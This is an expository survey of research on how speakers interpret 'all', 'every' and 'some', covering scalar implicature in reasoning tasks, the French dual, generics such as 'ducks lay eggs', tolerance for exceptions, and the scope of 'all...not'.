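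In another, the speaker knows the number but it doesn't matter. Someone who needs to write something down finds that the two pencils on her desk are broken, and says "Oh no, all my pencils are broken". She cares about whether she has a pencil that works. Similarly, a colleague may look up a seminar and find that just two people took it for credit. He sees two grades and concludes that the teacher has submitted grades for all her students. "All" still sounds natural, even though he now knows there were only two, because the question was whether any grades were missing.

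In the remaining case, one "every" is inside the scope of another. Suppose several people have applied for a job, and some have written one paper, some two and some more. "Every candidate sent every paper of theirs" is a normal thing to say if nobody held a paper back. If "every paper" required at least three papers, the candidates with one or two would make the sentence false. If it presupposed that the number wasn't two, listeners should conclude that no candidate had written exactly two, just as they conclude from "Every candidate sent both papers of theirs" that each candidate had written exactly two. They don't draw that conclusion from "every paper".

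Negation also counts against the idea that "all" means "all of at least three". If it did, someone with two broken legs could truthfully say "Not all my legs are broken", because she has only two legs. I doubt anyone would accept that sentence as true.

These are linguists' own judgments about a few examples, without numbers like those from the surveys on American kings. But the examples are fairly clear and consistent. They suggest that listeners normally expect "all" to cover two or more things, but that its truth conditions include no minimum of two or three.

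### French has no word for "both"

In 2007 Emmanuel Chemla pointed out a problem with using "both" to explain anti-duality. French speakers find "Léa s'est cassé tous les bras" ("Léa broke all her arms") as odd as English speakers find its translation. Yet French has no single word for "both", and speakers normally say "les deux bras" ("the two arms") instead.

Competition with "les deux bras" ("the two arms") doesn't explain why "tous les bras" ("all the arms") is odd for two arms. French also has "les trois" ("the three"), which is built the same way, so the same competition should make "tous" odd for three things. But French speakers can naturally say that Raphael, a Ninja Turtle with three fingers on each hand, broke all the fingers on his left hand. Chemla concluded that the concept of two must have a special status, so that speakers can compare "tous" with a meaning for which they have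 no word.

That explains "tous", but it also predicts oddness where speakers find none. English speakers find "None of the sides of this sheet of paper has been used" odd because a sheet has two sides and English has "neither". French has no word for "neither", and French speakers readily use "aucun" ("none") for the two sides. Similarly, "Which arm hurts?" is fine in English, but speakers of Icelandic and Japanese, which have a special "which" for two things, find the ordinary "which" odd in such a question. If an unspoken concept of two were enough to make a word odd, "aucun" and the English "which" should be as odd as "tous".

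Jeretič and colleagues propose a more detailed mechanism:

1. Every language has a dual, a form of the noun that means exactly two. In Slovenian it has its own ending. In French it sounds the same as the plural.
2. "Tous les verres" ("all the cups") could therefore mean either "all the cups", with any number of cups, or "all the cups, of which there are exactly two".
3. "Les deux verres" ("the two cups") expresses the second meaning without ambiguity and is no more complex. A principle they call Avoid Ambiguity then stops speakers from using "tous les verres" for that meaning.
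4. The dual version still counts as an alternative to the plural one. It has a stronger presupposition, so Maximize Presupposition makes "tous les verres" odd when there are exactly two cups.

Languages don't need a special form for three, so French speakers can use "tous" ("all") for three fingers. They can also use "aucun" ("none") for two sides, because its unambiguous equivalents, such as "aucun des deux" ("none of the two"), are longer.

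The fourth step is the most controversial, because it lets people compare a sentence with one that nobody can say. Grice proposed that listeners consider what the speaker could have said instead. *Core Concepts and Indirect Alternatives* stays close to this by counting the dual version as an alternative only because French speakers can express the same meaning with "les deux". A shorter paper by Jeretič, Gonzalez and colleagues, *dual as a core concept and the pronounceability of alternatives*, drops this condition and lets the unpronounceable version compete directly. Both accounts give the same results for "tous", so the French evidence doesn't favor either one.

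The principle Avoid Ambiguity is the weak point of this explanation, because languages have many ambiguous expressions with unambiguous equivalents. "Someone has watered every tree" can mean that one person watered them all or that each tree had somebody to water it. "Every tree has been watered" expresses the second meaning and is no more complex, but the first sentence stays ambiguous. Americans also still call the season "fall", although "autumn" is available. Jeretič and colleagues reply that the principle applies to smaller parts of a sentence, and that near-synonyms like "fall" and "autumn" differ in register. They accept that after these restrictions "all" may be nearly the only case left at the level of noun phrases. If so, the principle has little more support than the fact it is meant to explain.

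### Where the simple principle fails

Maximize Presupposition also has trouble in English. Percus noticed that "all" is odd in this sentence:

If John has exactly two students, he will invite all of them.

"Both of them" would be fine. But the principle compares whole sentences. The word "both" requires John to have two students, and the if-clause has already supposed that he does, so the whole sentence presupposes only that if John has exactly two students, he has two students, which is trivial. The sentence with "both" therefore presupposes no more than the one with "all", and the principle doesn't favour it.

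Percus's solution was to compare words. If two sentences are equally informative, speakers should use the one containing the word with the stronger presupposition. "Both" has a stronger presupposition than "all", wherever the words appear in the sentence.

Raj Singh kept the original principle but applied it to parts of sentences. A listener who reaches "he will invite all of them" is already supposing that John has exactly two students. That supposition satisfies the presupposition of "both", so the speaker should have used "both" instead of "all".

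Anvari (2018), in *A problem for Maximize Presupposition! (Locally)*, shows that Singh's solution doesn't explain why "I am critical of all of the two mainstream presidential candidates" is odd while "both of the two" is fine. "The two candidates" already presupposes that there are exactly two, so both versions have the same presupposition, even if we look only at part of the sentence. Percus's rule handles the example because it compares "all" with "both" regardless of what the rest of the phrase presupposes. Anvari suggests that Singh's solution might be repaired by comparing "all" and "both" only after the listener has processed the restrictor, but leaves the details open.

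Percus's rule does better on these English examples, but it needs a word with a stronger presupposition, and French doesn't have one. A follower of Percus could fill that gap with the silent dual from the analysis of "tous". The rule would then cover both languages, but it would also be subject to the doubts about Avoid Ambiguity.

### How many hats

Suppose a stranger says "All my hats are green" to someone who doesn't know how many hats she has. Strictly speaking, Maximize Presupposition doesn't forbid "all" here, because it does that only when both people already take it for granted that she has one hat or two. But people often say "my hat" or "both my hats" to someone who didn't know the number, and the listener accepts it. The stranger could have done the same if she had one hat or two, so her choice of "all" is still some evidence that she doesn't.

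"All my hats are green" is strong evidence that the speaker doesn't have just one hat. If she had one, "My hat is green" would be shorter and would tell the listener how many hats she has, while the plural "hats" would be misleading. It is hard to think of a reason for her to avoid the singular, unless she is joking or hiding something.

The evidence against two is weaker. "Both my hats are green" is no shorter than the sentence with "all", and "hats" is accurate for two. If she is explaining why she has nothing to wear to a funeral, the number may not matter to her, just as with the broken pencils. A listener who guesses that she has at least three hats will usually be right, but shouldn't be very surprised to learn that she has two.

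This reasoning doesn't rule out zero, because a speaker with no hats would also avoid "my hat" and "both my hats". The listener must infer "at least one" from something else, such as the presupposition that the speaker has hats or the assumption that she would have said so if she had none.

"All" doesn't set an upper limit either, so the listener can't tell whether she has three hats or thirty. She could have said "all three of my hats", but that is longer, and speakers don't normally give the number unless it matters.

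## How implicature changes answers in reasoning tasks

John Stuart Mill described scalar implicature about a century before linguists named it. In 1865 he criticised the philosopher Sir William Hamilton, who wanted logicians to use "some" to mean "some only", so that "Some As are B" would rule out "All As are B". Language Log's *One = only one?* (2011) quotes Mill's reply. If Mill tells a parent "I saw some of your children to-day", the parent may reasonably infer that he didn't see them all, "not because the words mean it", but because he would probably have said so if he had. Mill added that the parent must also assume he knew whether he had seen them all.

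Logicians sided with Mill, and reasoning tests use "some" to mean "at least one, and possibly all". But many people who take the tests read it as "some but not all", as the parent would. Someone who concludes from "Some of the artists are beekeepers" that some of them aren't will lose a mark, although she may have reasoned correctly from what she took the sentence to convey.

### From "some" to "not all", and back

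*Reasoning with 'Some'* (Van Tiel, Noveck and Kissine, 2018) sets out the modern version of Mill's argument. Suppose a teacher says "Some of the students passed".

1. She could have said "All of the students passed", which is just as short and more informative, because if all of them passed then some did.
2. If she believed that all of them had passed, she would have said so. So she doesn't believe it.
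3. She presumably knows the results, so she either believes that all of them passed or believes that not all did.
4. So she believes that not all of them passed.

The third step is Mill's condition about knowing the children. If the teacher has marked only half the papers, the listener can't take that step and can infer only that the teacher doesn't yet know whether all the students passed.

The same reasoning leads from "not all" to "some". A teacher who says "Not all of the students passed" could have said "None of the students passed", which is more informative, since if none passed then not all did. She knows the results and didn't say that, so she believes that some passed. This inference is invalid under a logic key, because "not all" is also true when everyone failed.

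Both arguments assume that there are students, because on the zero-or-more reading, "all" and "none" are the stronger statements only when the group has members.

How much a listener infers depends on what he needs to know. Noveck and Sperber (2007), in *The why and how of experimental pragmatics*, imagine a couple giving a dinner party. Henry has agreed to fetch the dessert as soon as guests start to arrive. When Jane calls out "Some of the guests have arrived", he sets off for the shop and has no reason to wonder whether everyone has come. But if he had just asked her whether all the guests were there, he would take the same words to mean that not all of them were.

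### Children who agree with the logic key

If "not all" is an inference and not part of what "some" means, people who are still learning to draw such inferences should do better by the logician's standard. Noveck (2001), in *When children are more logical than adults*, tested this with "might" and "must", which are related as "some" and "all" are. Participants saw two open boxes, one containing a parrot and a bear and the other only a parrot, and learned that a third, covered box had the same contents as one of these. The covered box therefore had to contain a parrot. A puppet then said, "There might be a parrot in the box".

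Only 35% of adults agreed with the puppet, compared with 74% of the children, who were five, seven and nine years old. The five-year-olds' answers are hard to interpret because these children did little better than guessing on questions about the bear. The seven-year-olds understood the task, and 80% of them agreed with the puppet.

Another experiment used the French word "certains" ("some") in sentences like "Some giraffes have long necks". According to Noveck's lecture *What children reveal about the enrichment of sentence meaning*, 89% of eight-year-olds and 85% of ten-year-olds accepted such sentences, but only 41% of adults did. The adults and children all knew that all giraffes have long necks, but most adults rejected the sentence because it suggests that some don't.

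Children can infer "not all" from "some" when the task is easier. Anna Papafragou and Julien Musolino told five-year-olds a story in which Mickey Mouse boasts of his skill at throwing hoops around a pole. Mickey succeeded with all the hoops, but a puppet said that he had succeeded with "some". The children objected more often than in a plainer version of the test, though still less often than adults. In a later French study, a puppet asked for some of the boxes to have a token, and the children only had to act on the request. Of the 34 four-year-olds, 25 acted as if "some" meant "not all".

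### Whether "not all" takes extra time

Stephen Levinson proposed that listeners add "not all" automatically when they hear "some", and remove it if the context requires. On this view, accepting "Some cows are mammals" should take longer than rejecting it, because accepting it requires undoing the "not all" inference. Noveck and Sperber predict the opposite, since they think listeners start from the literal meaning and narrow it only when they have a reason to.

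Bott and Noveck (2004) compared the two predictions in *Some utterances are underinformative*. (Lewis Bott is not the Bott of the German experiments with coloured shapes.) In one experiment, 32 people each judged 54 sentences, including nine like "Some cows are mammals". They judged these nine "true" 41% of the time and "false" 59%, and the "false" answers took longer. In another experiment, people answered more slowly and less accurately when they were told to read "some" as "some but not all".

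In this task, the answer that is wrong according to a logic key takes more work than the right one, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that wrong answers come from haste. Researchers still disagree about whether the inference is delayed. Grodner, Klein and colleagues, in *"Some," and possibly all, scalar inferences are not delayed*, had people follow spoken instructions containing "some" and concluded that listeners draw the inference immediately. Huang and Snedeker (2018), in *Some inferences still take time*, defend the view that it is delayed.

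This assumes that people who answer "false" are thinking "not all". Mikhail Kissine and Philippe De Brabanter challenged that assumption in 2023. They showed people a picture of an athlete who had scored with all twelve balls, along with the sentence "The player scored with some balls", then asked what the sentence meant. Even people who had called it false often chose "some, maybe all", which suggested that they had never thought "not all".

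Bull-Morales, Noveck and Bott (2026), in *Most pragmatic responses to underinformative some-statements are associated with scalar implicatures*, reanalysed the data. In one of the 2023 studies, people chose "some, but not all" 35% of the time after answering "false" and only 4% of the time after answering "true". If the answers were unrelated to the inference, the two figures should have been about the same. The picture may also have misled people, since "some, but not all" doesn't fit a picture in which every ball went in.

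Bull-Morales and her co-authors then ran three experiments of their own, with 52, 103 and 100 participants, using sentences like "Some elephants are mammals" without pictures.

| Chose "some but not all" as the meaning | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After answering "false" | 74% | 68% | 61% |
| After answering "true" | 30% | 28% | 18% |

This supports the usual interpretation of "false" for most people, but not everyone. Between 15% and 22% of the choices after "false" were "neither of the above". In the third experiment, the link between "false" and "not all" was clear only among people who gave the same answer to nearly every such sentence.

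### How people read a premise

In the simplest reasoning tests, people read one sentence and decide whether another follows from it. *Linguistic barriers to logical reasoning* (Haida, Crnič and Grodzinsky, 2018) reports figures from a 1983 study by Stephen Newstead and Richard Griggs.

| Premise | Proposed conclusion | Accepted | Logic key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some Ms are Ks | Some Ms are not Ks | 94% | doesn't follow |
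| Some Ms are not Ks | Some Ms are Ks | 83% | doesn't follow |
| All Ms are Ks | Some Ms are Ks | 73% | follows if there are Ms |
| No Ms are Ks | Some Ms are not Ks | 69% | follows if there are Ms |

No single reading of "some" makes all these answers right. A person who accepts the third row can go from "All Ms are Ks" to "Some Ms are Ks", and then by the first row to "Some Ms are not Ks", which contradicts "All Ms are Ks". At least 67% of the participants must have accepted both steps, since 94% accepted one and 73% the other.

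Haida and his co-authors suggest that people add implicatures to premises but not to conclusions. This is natural if people treat the premise as something a speaker has said and the conclusion as something to check. "Some Ms are Ks" then conveys "not all" in the first row, where it is the premise, but not in the third, where it is the conclusion.

Ian Begg and Grant Harris proposed in 1982 that people recognise only three possibilities: all, none, and some but not all. On this view, "Some Ms are Ks" and "Some Ms are not Ks" both describe the same mixed group. Begg and Harris, and Newstead in 1989, also gave people circle diagrams instead of sentences as conclusions. On the logician's reading, "Some As are B" fits four diagrams, because the circles can partly overlap, either can lie inside the other, or they can coincide. Adding "not all" leaves two, the partial overlap and the B circle inside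 the A circle. People's choices again showed the influence of "not all", and explaining the logical meaning of "some" didn't eliminate it.

Schmidt and Thompson (2008), in *"At Least One" Problem with "Some" Formal Reasoning Paradigms*, tested whether replacing "some" with a more explicit phrase changed people's answers. They asked 24 people without training in logic questions such as whether all the chemists in a room could be beekeepers, given that some of them were. With "some" in the premise, 36% of the answers were correct in formal logic, compared with 65% for "at least one" and 5% for "some but not all".

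In their second experiment, participants judged whether "some" follows from "all", and whether "some are not" follows from "none". They gave the logician's "yes" 58% of the time. When the conclusion said "at least one" instead of "some", that rose to 87%, and "no" answers fell from 35% to 3%. This agrees with Spychalska's view that people who resist the step from "all" to "some" are mostly not worried about an empty group. But the instructions described people gathered in a room, which gave participants a reason to assume that some of them were chemists.

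As a side effect of the new wording, people told that "At least one of the chemists is a beekeeper" answered "maybe" 20% of the time when asked whether some of the chemists were beekeepers. "Some" with a plural noun suggests more than one, and only one of the chemists might be a beekeeper.

### Why "All As are B" becomes "All Bs are A"

In a circle diagram, "All As are B" is true if the A circle lies inside a larger B circle or if the two circles coincide. People often consider only the second case, so they infer that all Bs are A. Logicians call this inference illicit conversion.

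One likely reason is that reversing the terms is valid with "some" and "no". If some artists are beekeepers, some beekeepers are artists, and if no artists are beekeepers, no beekeepers are artists. People who are used to this may also reverse the terms with "all".

Conversation also encourages it. A child who hears "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars" will conclude that she gets nothing if she doesn't mow it. Otherwise, why mention the lawn? The linguists Michael Geis and Arnold Zwicky described this habit of hearing "if" as "if and only if" in 1971. The textbook formula for "all" contains an "if", so the same habit would turn

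∀x(Ax → Bx) into ∀x(Ax ↔ Bx)

where the second formula means that a thing is an A if and only if it is a B. "All the children who finish their dinner get dessert" works in much the same way, since a child who left her dinner would not expect any.

Knowing the subject usually stops people from reversing an "all" sentence. They don't go from "All dogs are animals" to "All animals are dogs", for example. But reasoning tests tend to use letters, or invented groups of chemists and beekeepers, so that people can't rely on what they know, and this also removes the facts that would have stopped them from making the mistake.

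Conversion matters most in syllogisms, arguments with two premises that share a term. For example:

All miners are bikers. No miners are Italian. So some Italians are not bikers.

This argument is invalid, because every Italian might be a biker who doesn't mine. But if the miners and the bikers are the same people, then no bikers are Italian, and the conclusion follows as long as there are Italians.

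In 1971 John Ceraso and Angela Provitera rewrote the premises of syllogisms to remove such ambiguities. For example, a premise might say that whenever the speaker has a square block it is blue, but that he also has blue blocks that aren't square. The second half rules out the possibility that all the blue blocks are square. Newstead and Griggs (1999), in *Premise misinterpretation and syllogistic reasoning*, describe the resulting improvement in performance as substantial. But the improvement doesn't show how well people would do on the original problems if they read them correctly. Schmidt and Thompson point out that the longer premises carry extra information, which in some cases changes the conclusions that follow.

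### Misread premises or faulty inference

According to Schmidt and Thompson, the psychologist Mary Henle held in 1962 that people always reason logically, and that their apparent mistakes come from using different premises than the experimenter intended.

Newstead's later work counts against this, at least for "not all". In *Gricean implicatures and syllogistic reasoning* (1995), he reanalysed published results on syllogisms and ran four experiments. Errors that fit an implicature were common in simple tasks, but became rarer as the tasks became more logically demanding and almost disappeared in syllogisms. In *Quantifier interpretation and syllogistic reasoning* (2001), Roberts, Newstead and Griggs found that people's answers to syllogisms fitted conversion, alone or combined with "not all", but did not fit "not all" by itself.

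It would be strange if people read "some" differently once a second premise appeared. Stenning and Cox, in *Rethinking deductive tasks*, argue that appealing to particular implicatures is too narrow an approach to connect people's answers in one-premise and two-premise tasks. Schmidt and Thompson point out that when several causes produce errors at once, it is hard to say how many errors of one type to expect by chance, and so hard to conclude that implicature plays no part.

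In one study, 78 students were given syllogisms, half with "some" and half with "at least one". The logically correct answer to every critical question was "maybe". Replacing "some" with "at least one" raised correct answers from 22% to 44% for conclusions that an implicature would make false, and from 33% to 48% for conclusions that it would make true. The wording therefore played a part in the errors. But more than half the answers were still wrong with "at least one", and one known cause is that people confuse what could be true with what must be true.

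Haida and his co-authors separated these causes by choosing syllogisms according to what "not all" does to them. They left out any that conversion would affect. Here is one that an implicature makes valid:

All miners are bikers. Some miners are not Italian. So some Italians are bikers.

Read strictly, the premises "All Italians are bikers" and "Some miners are not Italian" allow that no miner is Italian. But the second premise suggests that some miners are Italian, and those miners would be bikers. In one study, 120 people each judged 100 syllogisms.

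| Kind of syllogism | Accepted |
| --- | --- |
| Invalid, with or without implicatures | 19% |
| Invalid, but valid if only the premise has its implicature | 56.4% |
| Invalid, but valid if the premise has its implicature, whether or not the conclusion does | 64.6% |
| Valid, but invalid if the conclusion has its implicature | 60.7% |
| Valid, with or without implicatures | 76.3% |

The first and last rows give a rough measure of plain mistakes, since "not all" can't affect the answer there. People accepted 19% of the invalid arguments in those rows and rejected nearly 24% of the valid ones, so Henle's view is too generous unless people misread these premises in some other way. But they accepted invalid arguments about three times as often when an implicature could make them valid. Other differences between the arguments may explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it. The evidence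 suggests that both plain mistakes and misreading lead to wrong answers, and that misreading causes many errors in some problems and none in others.

About half of the participants made few plain mistakes, and the researchers found two loose clusters among them. One was close to the pattern expected of people who ignore implicatures, and the other was close to the pattern expected of people who add implicatures only to the premises. Few participants followed either pattern consistently.

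Participants accepted about 80% of arguments like "All miners are bikers, some miners are Italian, so some Italians are bikers". They accepted only about half of arguments like "All bikers are miners, no miners are Italian, so some Italians are not bikers", which are valid only if there are Italians. Some people may have been using the zero-or-more reading, which allows groups to be empty. They may also have rejected the conclusion because the premises support a stronger one, "No Italians are bikers". Participants were no more likely to accept an argument that needed a non-empty group but supported no stronger conclusion, though the experiment included only one of that kind.

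### What a puzzle leaves the solver to guess

The Language Log post that quotes Mill began with a dispute over a probability puzzle. A speaker with two children says that one of them is a boy, and the solver must find the probability that "my other child" is a girl. Keith Ellis, a reader, took "one" to mean "at least one", but his friend insisted that it literally meant "only one".

On the friend's reading, the other child is certainly a girl. On Ellis's reading, the possible families, in order of birth, are boy and boy, boy and girl, and girl and boy. If these are equally likely, the probability that the other child is a girl is 2/3. But the words "my other child" suggest that the speaker has a particular boy in mind. If he does, and the children's sexes are independent, the probability is 1/2.

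One commenter argued that "only one" can't be the intended reading because it makes the puzzle trivial. This argument is itself a conversational inference, since it assumes the person asking has a worthwhile question. Another commenter said that such puzzles use "logic puzzle English", which lacks the implicatures of ordinary English, and that anyone who uses it without warning is being unfair.

But a solver can't ignore everything a puzzle leaves unsaid. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host opens another with no prize behind it and offers a switch. The standard advice to switch depends on the host always doing this, which many versions of the puzzle don't mention. If he opened a door only when the contestant had already found the prize, switching would always lose. So the solver of the first puzzle has to drop the assumption that the speaker has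 told her as much as he could, while the Monty Hall solver has to supply the host's unstated rule. A solver told by a liar that all his hats are green has to make the same kind of choice about whether the liar owns any.

Puzzle setters can reduce the guessing by writing "at least one, possibly all" where they mean it. They could also include a worked example. In a second version of the parrot experiment, Noveck first had participants practise on boxes containing a horse and a fish, with pointed questions about what the covered box could contain. After this practice, 75% of adults agreed that there "might" be a parrot, up from 35%.

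## Which things count, which exceptions pass, and what "not" applies to

A puzzle setter who writes "at least one, possibly all" makes clear how many things the sentence requires. But even when the group is large, speakers and logicians can disagree about which things "all" covers, whether a few exceptions matter, what a nearby "not" applies to, and whether the property belongs to each thing separately or to all of them together. They usually agree about when each possible meaning is true and disagree only about which one the speaker expressed.

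### Which things the speaker means

A host who looks round the table and says "Everyone is here" isn't claiming that the whole human race has come to dinner. She means the guests she invited. Linguists call this domain restriction: the context limits the things that a quantifier covers. Her sentence amounts to

∀x((Px ∧ Cx) → Hx)

where P stands for "is a person", H for "is here" and C for "was on the guest list". No word in her sentence corresponds to C.

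In *A New Look at the ‘Generic Overgeneralisation’ Effect*, Lazaridou-Chatzigoga, Katsos and Stockall adapt an example from von Fintel: "There was rhubarb pie for dessert. Everyone developed a rash." Here "everyone" covers the people who ate the pie. Linguists disagree about where this restriction comes from. Some think the noun or the quantifier carries a silent variable, which the context fills in. Others think listeners add the restriction by general reasoning, or that the sentence is about a particular situation and "everyone" covers only the people in it. In any case, listeners assume the speaker means something sensible, so they don't take "everyone" to mean all of humanity.

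Other words in the sentence can also narrow the group. "Most people consider their dog an integral family member" is about dog owners, because "their dog" presupposes that each person has a dog. *When “all the five circles” are four* (Geurts and van Tiel, 2014) examines how far such narrowing can go. Adults normally apply "all" only to the things the noun names, so that "all the circles" covers only circles, but young children often don't. In 1959 Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget described a child who saw fourteen blue circles and some blue and red squares. Asked whether all the circles were blue, the child said no, because there were two blue squares.

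Geurts and van Tiel suspected that adults sometimes ignore the noun phrase too. They showed people a picture of five circles and four squares. Lines joined four of the circles to squares of the same colour, and the fifth circle had no line. People then judged a sentence which claimed that the circles matched the colour of the squares they were joined to. Only its opening words differed from group to group:

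| Opening words | Accepted |
| --- | --- |
| "Every circle" | 87% |
| "Each of these circles" | 87% |
| "Each of these five circles" | 13% |

Most people were willing to leave out the fifth circle until the sentence included the number five. Even then, many people accepted the sentence for some pictures. When the researchers put a spare square next to the spare circle, acceptance of "each of these five circles" rose to 35%. In a similar picture with two colours instead of three, it was 68%. In another picture, only two of seven circles were joined to squares, but 65% accepted the sentence about "each of these seven circles".

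The spare circles were easy to overlook, since a circle with no square can't have the wrong colour. Nothing here suggests that people would ignore a red circle joined to a blue square. But the layout of a picture can change answers to much simpler sentences. In another experiment, 50 people judged "All of the squares are red" against one of two pictures, both containing grey squares. When the red squares stood out as a group in the foreground, 52% accepted the sentence. The other picture had more red in it, but its extra small red squares blurred the grouping, and only 16% accepted the sentence.

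Logicians accept this, because they also choose a domain before they evaluate a formula. Someone who objects that the Pope isn't at the dinner is evaluating a different proposition from the one the host expressed.

### Why people agree that all ducks lay eggs

"Ducks lay eggs" is a generic, a sentence that generalises about a kind without a quantifier such as "all" and allows exceptions. Generics don't simply mean "most". People accept "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although more than 99% of mosquitoes don't carry it, and tend to reject "Canadians are right-handed", although most Canadians are.

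Adding "all" ought to rule out exceptions, so "All ducks lay eggs" should be false, since male ducks lay none. In *Do all ducks lay eggs?*, Leslie, Khemlani and Glucksberg (2011) asked 56 English speakers whether they agreed with several kinds of statements.

| Kind of statement | Accepted as a generic | Accepted with "all" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tigers have stripes (true of every normal member) | 96% | 78% |
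| Lions have manes, ducks lay eggs (true of one sex) | 85% | 51% |
| Cars have radios (common, but not part of what a car is) | 82% | 13% |
| Pit bulls maul children (rare but alarming) | 77% | 14% |

The last two rows show that these people understood "all". They went wrong mainly when the property seemed to belong to the nature of the kind. Leslie and her co-authors think that generics express the mind's basic way of generalising, and that people must override it to judge a statement with "all". Sometimes they fail to, and judge the generic instead. Similarly, three-year-olds in earlier research answered "Do all shoes have laces?" just as other three-year-olds answered "Do shoes have laces?", but coped well with questions about whether all the crayons were in a box.

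To check whether people accept statements like "All ducks lay eggs" because they don't know the facts, the researchers gave 40 people a knowledge test with items such as "Male ducks lay eggs". They dropped one item because 73% of participants believed that female cardinals are red. People correctly rejected the remaining false statements 84% of the time. Those who took the knowledge test first accepted the "all" statements 32% of the time, compared with 50% for those who took it afterwards. The reminder helped, but in 19% of cases people who had just rejected a statement like "Male ducks lay eggs" went on to accept the matching "all" statement.

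They might instead have understood "all ducks" as "all kinds of duck", such as mallards and eiders, which would make the sentence true. But when 16 people paraphrased the statements, only 1% of the paraphrases mentioned kinds. Lazaridou-Chatzigoga and colleagues reply that people can interpret a sentence one way without being able to report that interpretation later.

They also suggest that people use "all" loosely to mean "almost all", as when someone wearing clothes says he left all his clothes behind. This explains the tigers well, since tigers without stripes are rare, but not the ducks, since about half of all ducks are male.

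Domain restriction is the most serious rival explanation. If listeners take "all ducks" to mean the ducks that could lay eggs, the adult females, they are right to accept "All ducks lay eggs." Leslie and colleagues tried to prevent this reading by telling 27 people to suppose there were 431 million ducks in the world before they judged the statement. Acceptance of such statements fell from 51% to 30%, and they conclude that restriction can't be the whole explanation. But Lazaridou-Chatzigoga and her co-authors point out that a population figure doesn't prevent anyone from thinking only of females, and may even make people think as they would in a biology class.

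People can't restrict "all" however they like, or they could have accepted "All cars have radios" by thinking only of cars with radios. The restriction would have to follow a familiar division such as sex. With that limit, it is still a good explanation for many of the answers about ducks and lions, but not for those about tigers.

Whether speakers and logicians disagree about truth here depends on which explanation is right. People who were thinking of females or of kinds of duck expressed a different, true proposition. But people who replaced "All ducks lay eggs" with the generic "Ducks lay eggs" made a mistake, and would probably admit it if someone pointed out that drakes don't lay eggs.

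### How "all" makes exceptions matter

Sentences about a particular group can also tolerate exceptions. At three in the morning, you can reasonably say "The townspeople are asleep" even if the night watchman is awake. Saying "All the townspeople are asleep" would be unreasonable, or at least open to fair objection.

In *Musings on Homogeneity and Non-Maximality*, Križ connects this tolerance with the gap between true and false used in his account of "Emily fed giraffes". The table shows the idea applied to the town.

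| Sentence | Everyone is asleep | Only the watchman is awake | Nobody is asleep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The townspeople are asleep | true | neither | false |
| The townspeople aren't asleep | false | neither | true |
| All the townspeople are asleep | true | false | false |
| Not all the townspeople are asleep | false | true | true |

As with the single giraffe, a speaker can use a sentence that falls in the gap if the exception doesn't matter for her purposes. Linglib's *Križ (2016): Homogeneity, Non-Maximality, and All*, a summary of Križ's fuller theory, states the rule that speakers should say only what is "true enough for current purposes". Adding "all" removes the gap, so one person awake makes the sentence false, and speakers shouldn't say what is false even when the exception is harmless.

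Even without "all", the sentence would be a bad report for a burglar planning to cross the square, because he would care about the watchman.

Experiments confirm that tolerance for exceptions depends on what matters. Romoli and colleagues (2024), in *Putting plural definites into context*, asked people to judge sentences such as "Every girl opened her presents" after telling them either that opening the presents was forbidden or that it was required. If opening them is forbidden, a girl who opened some has broken the rule just as a girl who opened them all has, so the unopened presents hardly matter. If opening them is required, the unopened presents do matter. The rule affected judgments of positive sentences more than judgments of negative ones like "No girl opened her presents".

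Alexandropoulou, Erbach and colleagues, in *Non-maximality effects in gestural plural predication*, found the same pattern when the prediction had no plural noun phrase. In their videos, a man made a prediction by saying "Sam will" and then miming grabbing with both hands in place of a verb. The 862 participants in the final analysis saw that Sam had taken two of the four objects on a shelf, and rated the prediction's accuracy. They rated it as more accurate when the rules of the house made the remaining objects irrelevant. So the tolerance for exceptions doesn't seem to come from a special meaning of "the".

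"All" also reduced tolerance for exceptions in every row of the table about tigers and ducks, though by very different amounts. It does so most reliably when the speaker has a definite group in mind, and in those cases speakers and logicians agree. If the watchman is awake, "All the townspeople are asleep" is false, and a speaker who is challenged will usually weaken the claim to "almost all".

### What "not" applies to

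"All the horses didn't jump" can mean that none of them jumped or that not all of them did. With H for "is one of the horses" and J for "jumped", the two meanings are:

- ∀x(Hx → ¬Jx), "none of the horses jumped"
- ¬∀x(Hx → Jx), "not all the horses jumped"

Linguists call the part of a sentence that a word like "all" or "not" applies to its scope. In the formula for "none", "all" has "not" inside its scope, which matches the order of the English words. In the formula for "not all", "not" has "all" inside its scope. If there are several horses and none of them jumped, both formulas are true. If two jumped and one refused, only "not all" is true. If there are no horses, "none" is vacuously true and "not all" is false.

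A few extra words can settle whether "all … not" means "not all" or "none". In a 1973 study by Guy Carden, everyone preferred "not all" for "All the boys didn't arrive, did they?", and everyone heard "none" in "All the boys didn't leave until midnight". Annina Neukom-Hermann studied 469 examples of "all … not", mostly from written British English. She judged that 54% meant "not all" and 17% "none". In the rest, "all" referred to a group as a whole.

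Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Plausibility guides interpretation*, propose that listeners favour the meaning that is more likely to be true, given what they already believe. If three marbles are each independently red with probability p, "Every marble isn't red" can mean that none is red, which has probability (1 − p)³, or that not all are red, which has probability 1 − p³.

| Chance that any one marble is red | "None is red" is true | "Not all are red" is true |
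| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 72.9% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 27.1% |

"Not all" is always more likely to be true than "none", since it is true whenever "none" is, and the gap grows greatly as red marbles become more common. In the full model, the listener also considers how useful each meaning would be. She would learn exactly how many marbles are red from "none", so she may prefer that meaning when red marbles are rare. If she expects most marbles to be red, she concludes that the speaker meant "not all".

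This may explain why children's answers to such sentences vary so much. In earlier studies, children aged four to six saw two of three horses jump over a fence and heard "Every horse didn't jump over the fence". They usually accepted it less than 10% of the time. Acceptance rose to 50 to 60% if they had first seen all the horses jump over a log, or if the speaker began with "Every horse jumped over the log, but". Either change would lead a child to expect successful jumps.

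To test the idea on real speech, Attali and colleagues searched transcripts of American radio and television and found 390 sentences with "every", "everyone" or similar followed by "not". In one, a caller complained to Michael Eisner, the head of Disney, that its animation work had all moved to California. Eisner replied that "everything has not moved to California" and described what would stay in Florida, so he clearly meant "not all". In another, eight days after the September 11 attacks, a chief executive said that everyone who had been in his firm's New York office "isn't there anymore", which readers clearly understood to mean that none of them were still there.

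The researchers showed people these sentences with a few lines of context and asked them to place a slider between "none" and "not all". About 53% of the judgments were strongly for "not all" and 29% strongly for "none". Readers leaned towards "not all" in 50 of the 59 cases where someone had just stated the positive version, as Eisner's caller did.

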